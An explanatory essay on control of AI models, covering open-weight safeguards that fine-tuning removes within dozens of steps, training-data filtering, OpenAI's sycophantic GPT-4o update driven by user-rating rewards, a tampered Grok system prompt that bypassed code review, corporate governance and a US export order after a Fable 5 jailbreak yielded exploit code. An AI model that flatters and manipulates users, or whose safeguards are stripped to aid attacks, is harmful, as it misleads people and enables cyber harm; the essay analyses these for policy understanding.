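Researchers are working on ways to identify a model from its weights alone. Some methods add a hidden mark during training, and others compare two sets of weights to test whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues think such methods could help researchers study how models spread and help developers enforce licences. The methods work only on models that someone can examine, so they cannot identify a copy running privately behind a company's website unless the mark also shows up in its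 answers.

### Safeguards built into the weights

Developers can also try to build protection into the model itself, so that every copy of the weights carries it. They may train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress dangerous knowledge. Or they may remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

The first approach has held up poorly. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and a developer's own training can take a very large number of them. Casper and colleagues report that further training has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps. Even the most resistant methods lasted only several hundred steps when outside teams tested them, although their inventors had often reported much better results. People have fine-tuned thousands of the text models now in circulation specifically to disable their safeguards.

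Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so an insurer that trains an open model on its past claims would need to test the safeguards again afterwards.

Removing material from the training data works better for some subjects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats before training began. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the resulting models withstood thousands of steps of hostile training, and that the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtering also discarded many harmless documents, and the models could still answer questions about the missing subject when given a text that contained the answer.

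However, another team found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but is much less effective for general tendencies, such as producing abuse, or for narrow scientific topics. They also doubt that thousands of training steps are much of a barrier, because that much training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be harder, but nobody has established how hard it is.

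Hacking is an especially awkward case because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a program also helps its owner fix it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept the general programming tasks. On Moonshot's own test of attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, a version trained with that data succeeded on 90.5 per cent of tasks, and the published version on 81.0 per cent.

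Maier welcomes the comparison, which few developers publish, and calls the effect modest. It may be modest partly because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3, so the filtering came after the model had already learned a great deal. The 81 per cent figure is also for the model as Moonshot released it, and doesn't show how the model would perform after someone else had trained it further.

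Few developers publish tests of how hostile fine-tuning affects the safety of their open-weight models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release. For most others, the public safety results describe the model as released, which any user can change.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An open-weight release cannot be revoked, so whatever the model can do stays available permanently. This matters more as open models get better. How soon a new ability becomes permanently available depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

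In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December. He took an open model's score on a combined index of tests and found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

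The result depends on the day of measurement, because the gap widens until the next open release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and averages over a longer period. Its *Open-weight models* reports a typical gap of four months since January 2026.

The gap between open and closed models has been somewhat wider for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the closed models with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, then the strongest open model on Epoch AI's measure. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's testers met little resistance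 from the open models' safeguards.

Even when the gap between open and closed models stays steady, the abilities that developers can't withdraw keep growing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one AISI tried. About five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for approved partners only, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that matched it on those tests. Anthropic still decides who may use Mythos 5, but that decision now does less to limit who has a model capable of such attacks.

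AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Moonshot also relies on the gap. According to Maier, the company does not want its open releases to let hackers do more than they already can, and it argues that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer follows it, each increase in closed models' hacking ability becomes permanently available in open models a few months later.

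### The case for openness

Developers cannot recall open weights, and this permanence also protects the user. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, describes open weights as "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". If the insurer had built its claims assistant on its own copy of an open model, it would have avoided most of the problems of API access. Its test results would stay valid for as long as it kept the same weights and settings, and it could rerun an old decision when a policyholder disputed it. No developer could change a filter or quietly weaken the answers, and policyholders' messages would never leave the insurer's systems.

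Customers of Fable 5 lost access in June 2026 because of a government order to Anthropic, a dispute in which they had no part. An organisation running its own copy of an open-weight model would have carried on working, because the dispute could not interrupt its service.

Open weights also let outsiders check developers' claims. Some research requires the weights because it examines or alters the calculations inside the model. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 in 2025 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time, and AISI's work on model transparency depends on such access. With a closed model, the public mostly learns what the developer chooses to publish or what testers can infer from the model's answers.

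*Responsibility follows control* also argues that the people who build a product around a model are best placed to prevent harm. The model only produces outputs, while they decide which data it can reach, whether it can delete a file or pay a claim, and when a person must approve. Open weights "unbundle control", in the essay's phrase, and leave each of these decisions with the party closest to its effects. On this view, a closed developer that keeps control of everyone's model concentrates a great deal of power while knowing little about any particular use.

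The essay accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument against its position. It would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is hard to meet if another developer, perhaps in another country, is about to publish a similar model. As of July 2026, the essay's author had seen no public evidence that any open model made catastrophic harm much easier, but thought one eventually would.

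Many companies share this general position. In 2026, more than 230 organisations signed a letter defending open weights after reports that American officials were considering limits on the use of Chinese models. Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

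### Who can use the control

The case that control passes with the copy is strongest for small models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of downloads. Many of these run on a good personal computer, and a competent programmer can fine-tune one cheaply. The owners of these copies can run, stop, configure, observe and retrain them. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best models' performance within a year.

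Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 280 times the size of a model with 10 billion weights, so most people who want to use it will send requests through a host's API. The host decides which version they get, what to log and when to withdraw the service. These customers can still change hosts or check the service against the published weights, but the right to download the weights is of little use to a business without the hardware to hold all 5.6 terabytes.

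Retraining is also unevenly available. Fine-tuning a large model for a particular task takes skilled staff and rented hardware, which a big insurer could afford. Producing a successor as good as the developer's next release is much harder. Computing power, data and technical talent are highly concentrated, as Cen and colleagues point out, and the firms that control them can set prices and influence risks for everyone further down the chain. An insurer that wants a better model than this year's Kimi will probably wait for next year's, much as the Pentagon needed the next Claude. Unlike the Pentagon, though, the insurer can choose among improvements by anyone who works on the published weights.

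Inspection requires expertise more than hardware. Anyone can read the 2.8 trillion numbers that make up the weights, but a reader cannot tell from them what the model will do with an unusual claim. Finding out requires tests, and often specialists. Training data would help, but most publishers do not disclose theirs, and Maier notes that Moonshot's announcement gave no details of it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, owning a copy lets the insurer act on what it knows about the model, but does not by itself raise *E*, the insurer's chance of gaining that knowledge.

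Organisations without these skills can hire a firm that has them. A hospital could pay a specialist firm to adapt an open model, test it and run it on the hospital's own machines, and could later replace that firm without changing the model. Customers of a closed model don't have this choice, because only the developer can authorise anyone to work on the weights. This may be the most practical benefit of openness for customers large enough to pay for help. A smaller customer that buys the finished service would mostly depend on the firm that hosts or modified the model instead of on the developer.

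A model often affects people who do not use it. The policyholder with the flooded kitchen does not choose the insurer's model, and she cannot see the system prompt, the logs or the reason for a refusal even though the weights are public. She gains if a researcher finds a fault in the model and the insurer acts on it. Otherwise, she has no more control than before, because control has moved from the developer to the insurer.

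## Why the owning company may not control its own model

Keeping a model's weights private avoids the problems of open publication but does not guarantee control over how the model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI claimed title to GPT-4o and held all five means of control over it, but released an overly flattering version that it soon had to withdraw. OpenAI's own published rules discouraged such flattery.

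### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The fault came from the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and reward signals score them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and decides how much each one counts, but the model's behaviour depends on how the signals combine.

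The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total and user ratings for the rest, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.64. If the main signal counts for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.70. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although nobody had chosen flattery as a goal. The effect of the real update was harder to foresee because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each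 change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly gave good results. The automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the safety tests focused mainly on ways a malicious user could cause harm. In a trial, a small number of ChatGPT users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who talked to it said it felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

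The user trial was especially weak evidence. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the fault. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to be rated well. OpenAI had to weigh these results against a few testers' impressions, and later described its decision to launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI had all the means of control, so it could correct the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could choose what to reward and could undo the result, but it learned how the model's behaviour had changed only after releasing it.

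OpenAI has since said it will treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but they won't help with a fault that nobody has thought to test for, and OpenAI accepts that its tests will never catch everything.

### Can anyone own a system they cannot predict?

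In *Unownability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy argues that the inability to predict AI undermines ownership as well as control. He holds that a person who claims to own an intangible thing must show that they control it, and that controlling an intelligent system requires understanding how it makes decisions and predicting them. Because people can do neither with advanced AI, he concludes that nobody can properly claim to own it.

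He supports the point about prediction with a short proof by contradiction. A less intelligent agent that could predict every decision of a more intelligent one would be at least as intelligent itself. On understanding, he argues that an advanced system's explanations would either leave out most of the real process or be too complex for people to follow.

Yampolskiy also argues that users can be satisfied with a system they don't control. He imagines an AI that designs a vaccine by a process nobody understands. The vaccine works well in trials but makes the grandchildren of everyone who takes it infertile, and people find out too late. The GPT-4o trial was a much milder case of the same thing, since the users who tried the new version liked it.

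The weak step in the argument is the claim that ownership requires this kind of control. A woman who owns a mare can sell it, recover it from a thief and keep its foals, even though she can't predict when it will bolt or explain why it did. A lottery winner owns a prize she could not foresee winning, which counts against Yampolskiy's claim that nobody has a natural right to own an outcome they could not foresee. Ownership usually does involve being able to exclude others and take the profits. OpenAI could do both with GPT-4o throughout April 2025, and the update did not weaken its claim to the model.

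His other arguments concern proof and enforcement. A rival can distil a model, and a thief can alter stolen weights until the owner can no longer identify them. Hidden marks in a model would help, but researchers have found ways to remove them. These difficulties add to the doubts about copyright in weights, but property that is easy to steal and disguise still has an owner.

Yampolskiy adds that the law might one day give AI systems rights, which would make owning one a form of slavery. The developer would then lose title because of the system's new legal status rather than its unpredictability.

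His case is stronger as an argument about control, but the proof shows only that people can't predict *every* decision of a more intelligent system. A weak chess player can't predict a chess program's moves, but can predict that it will win and can close the program. Similarly, an insurer that can't predict its claims assistant's decisions can still require staff to approve payments.

The GPT-4o update also shows that developers can fail to predict how a model will behave even when it is not smarter than they are. The comparison with animals overstates how well developers can predict their models. People have kept horses for thousands of years and know roughly how they misbehave, but each newly trained version of a model may have faults that the last one did not, and it can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day.

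### The employees who can change a model

One person can change a system prompt in minutes, whereas training is slow and involves many people. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt for the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

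xAI already had a check against this. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", the company said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). At least one person could therefore change the live prompt without a colleague's approval. The review seems to have been a procedure that staff were expected to follow, with no technical barrier to stop someone who skipped it.

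The public has only xAI's account of what happened. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Outsiders can't tell whether the person responsible was a junior engineer with too much access or someone senior enough to ignore the rules. Tighter permissions would stop the engineer, but might not stop a senior person who could order someone else to make the change.

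xAI promised three new safeguards, which Gonzales listed for the technology site eWeek. It would publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, provided that the published text matches the one in use. Monitoring can't prevent a bad change, but it can shorten the time before someone reverses it.

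xAI blamed the third incident, in July, on a bad update. Stricter review is less reliable against a mistake of that kind, because a reviewer who doesn't see the problem will approve the change in good faith. OpenAI's staff followed their procedure with GPT-4o and still released a faulty model.

Companies can't make system prompts too hard to change, because they also edit them to make urgent repairs. OpenAI limited the damage from GPT-4o on a Sunday night by editing its system prompt, which is also how somebody tampered with Grok. Requiring a second engineer's approval would have stopped one person from changing Grok's prompt alone, and would probably have delayed OpenAI's repair by only a few minutes. Requiring a committee's approval could have delayed the repair by days.

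### OpenAI's board

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last. OpenAI was then a non-profit whose board controlled a for-profit business. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

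Accounts differ on how much the dispute was about safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, cites an independent review that attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for it.

OpenAI's board depended on employees it could not compel to stay. If they had gone to Microsoft, OpenAI would have kept its weights but lost most of the people able to train a successor. Unlike Berle and Means's shareholders, who lost control because their votes were scattered, OpenAI's directors had the votes they needed but lost because the employees acted together.

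Gioino describes a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, that compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales in Israel through the local licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value, and the next year it overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians of a company's mission can hurt investors and also bring about the result they wanted to prevent. At OpenAI, Fried says, Altman is still in charge and the directors who cared about safety are gone.

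Both cases show that a legal power is little use if using it provokes people who can get around it. But two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained their decision to the staff, and OpenAI might have acted differently under a different chief executive.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

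That is a clearer power than the 2023 board had over releases, but Fried doubts that the new directors are any more constrained than the old ones. He says Altman chose them, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but worries that directors on both boards will be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions to the overlap include the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

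### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic separated money from votes more deliberately. On 18 November, it priced its offering of 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, including Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
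| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Class A shareholders will lose any such vote in which the co-founders oppose them. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the co-founders would keep this power even if they gave away 98 per cent of their shares. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as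 the Class A votes. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

The trust has five trustee seats, one of them empty. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The trust has the right to elect most of the board, but a vacancy can leave it without a majority. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

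It is also unclear how firmly the trust holds its powers. In June, Fried said a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. He thought this made the structure workable, because trustees who feared removal would not go too far. loops found no such mechanism in Anthropic's corporate charter and presumed it was in the trust's agreement, which is not public. After the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the co-founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the trustees may have more to fear from the co-founders and employees, whom they are meant to supervise, than from outside investors.

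### Who could stop a release

None of these bodies trains the models or runs the machines, so each would have to act through someone who does. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's committee can overrule a decision to release it.

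Anthropic's filing is less clear about who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. The board supervises management, so it could presumably order a delay. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the members of the board's safety and risk committee as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

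The trust has no direct power over model releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, and by then the model might already be public. The co-founders' special share doesn't give them direct power over releases either. Dario Amodei can hold back a model because he is chief executive, and he could still do so if the share lapsed.

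Directors who ordered a delay would have some legal protection. An ordinary company's board may be sued for turning down a large profit, whereas a public benefit corporation's board must also consider the people its decisions affect. The law allows that board to choose a costly delay but doesn't require it to. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when that benefit conflicts with profit.

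A body that can stop a release also has to know when to do so. Suppose OpenAI's committee had held its present powers in April 2025 and had asked about the GPT-4o update. A summary would have shown good automated results, no failed safety tests and satisfied users, and a careful committee might well have approved it. To decide otherwise, its members would have needed to hear the expert testers' doubts and learn that no test covered sycophancy. They would also have needed to know that an update was coming, and OpenAI, which expected it to be "fairly subtle", did not announce it in advance.

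In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a committee has formal authority but a low *E*, and will mostly approve what management proposes. It could raise *E* by having its own technical staff, direct contact with the testers and enough time before each launch to ask for more tests. Fan and Nguyen, who compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. The committee would have the job of asking these questions, but would still need access to the answers.

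A committee that reviews releases would also have missed the change to Grok, because it was an edit to a model already in use. The edit took effect in the middle of the night, without the approval that xAI's rules required. Only a safeguard in the system that accepted the edit, or an engineer watching Grok's replies at that hour, could have stopped it in time.

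## Government orders over models the state does not own

A government can stop a model from being offered without owning it, running it or helping to choose the developer's board. On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide, three days after launch.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

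Officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, and it refused. Some news coverage said the company had 90 minutes' notice, a figure that Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* both attribute to a source on Anthropic's side. According to Fox Business, the figure comes from the first phone call, when officials reportedly asked for Fable 5 to come down within 90 minutes and gave no details. The 90 minutes therefore applied to the informal request. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately.

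The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by NewsTimes as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

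Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's location doesn't show whether the order applies, since it covered a French engineer working in Chicago but not an American working in Paris. Many users also reach a model through another company's product. When a policyholder writes to an insurer's claims assistant, for example, the developer sees the insurer's API key but doesn't know the policyholder's nationality.

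This explains the first evening better than the two weeks that followed. In that time Anthropic could perhaps have checked the staff of some large American customers, but the threat of criminal penalties was a good reason not to risk mistakes. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

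### How access became an export

Export controls usually restrict what leaves the country, such as advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can set them by publishing rules or by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

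The order covered people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under it, an American firm that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office counts as exporting the design to India. Lutnick applied the same idea to Claude, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the safeguards.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

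It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet exports anything, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Three BIS advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which normally means revealing something like source code, and a Claude user sees neither the code nor the weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

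The government could answer that distillation lets a foreign rival extract a model's abilities from its answers. But as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, and the rules don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, based on export law's definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a cyberattack might itself qualify. This argument would cover working attack code much more easily than help with a spreadsheet, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

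Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

### The disputed reasons and the settlement

Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed nothing special because every other model it tested could write the same demonstration attack, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official gave a different reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which fixing the jailbreak would not have removed: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

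These positions partly reflect different tests for when to restrict a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two. Under the first, a government considers what a model adds to the abilities attackers already have. Under the second, it considers only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's results, if right, are nearly decisive under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second, stricter test, because a government can't "un-export" an ability once it has spread. That test is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But it could cover nearly every leading model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with similar hacking skills.

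On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because it had few users and the government knew who they were. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

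Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain the phrase, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic published four commitments of its own. It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of this continued work already under way.

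Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. Government pressure therefore changed how Fable 5 was configured as well as who could use it, although officials did not alter the model themselves.

### Why the order worked

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic could cut off all access to the models. Amazon's cloud service also sold access, and LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke it for "all users in all regions". The government had to find only one company, which was American and had a great deal to lose by disobeying. It relied on Anthropic's ability to exclude users and stop the models.

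The US government would have had more trouble stopping an installed copy. Suppose a Canadian bank had been running Fable 5 on its own computers. An order to Anthropic could have kept the bank from getting the next version, but its existing copy would have kept working. To stop that copy, the government would have needed some power over the bank or help from Canada. If American companies had held the copies, the government could have ordered each company to stop using them, provided it knew which companies had them.

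The legal position is nearly the reverse. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, since sending the file abroad transfers the technology itself. Officials could therefore block delivery of an installed copy with much less legal doubt than they could block access to a hosted model. After delivery, they would have no quick way to enforce their sound legal claim, whereas they enforced their claim over Fable 5 almost completely despite its doubtful legal basis.

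For published weights, the same order would achieve much less. Commerce could try to make an American developer take down its files and hold back its next model, but existing copies would remain. The export rules also exempt widely disseminated software. Forrest (2026) warns in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that orders made after release won't always work, particularly against open models. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help, but only "at the right chokepoints".

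A government can probably exert control through the companies that host large models for others. Lawfare reports proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the treasury secretary has said sanctions are "on the table". These measures would mainly affect large models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which most people use through a host. The government's legal authority may also be limited. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models.

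### Government access before release

President Trump had signed an executive order setting out a gentler procedure on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners with officials. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

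Agencies finished the framework in early August. The White House shared it with participating companies but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers would have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. It also reported that the framework covered only closed models and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

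The exclusion of open models is awkward because review before publication is officials' only chance to prevent an open model's spread. If they miss a danger in a closed model, they can still order the developer to withdraw it, as they did with Fable 5. One defence of the exclusion is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them to a voluntary American review.

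OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

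### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He set out the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, where he works. He argues that the government now decides what standards a leading model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, although no single step created a licence requirement. OpenAI agreed to delay its launch two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

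The administration says the framework is voluntary. Under the executive order, nothing in the section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a basis in statute. On this view, a company that accepts a request does so voluntarily, and the export order was a separate response to a particular danger.

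That disclaimer only prevents officials from using the framework as authority for a licence. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export control. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). Developers would therefore be unwise to treat the review as optional.

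Conner's description therefore seems fair for the companies with the most capable closed models, although GPT-5.6 is only one case and OpenAI might have agreed anyway. But developers have most of the burden of a licence without the published criteria, deadline for decisions and way to appeal that a conventional licensing system would have.

### Public power and hidden grounds

The June order gave the public an otherwise unavailable way to stop a private company's model when the company disagrees about the danger. Customers can only leave, and Anthropic's trustees would have had to work through the board. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

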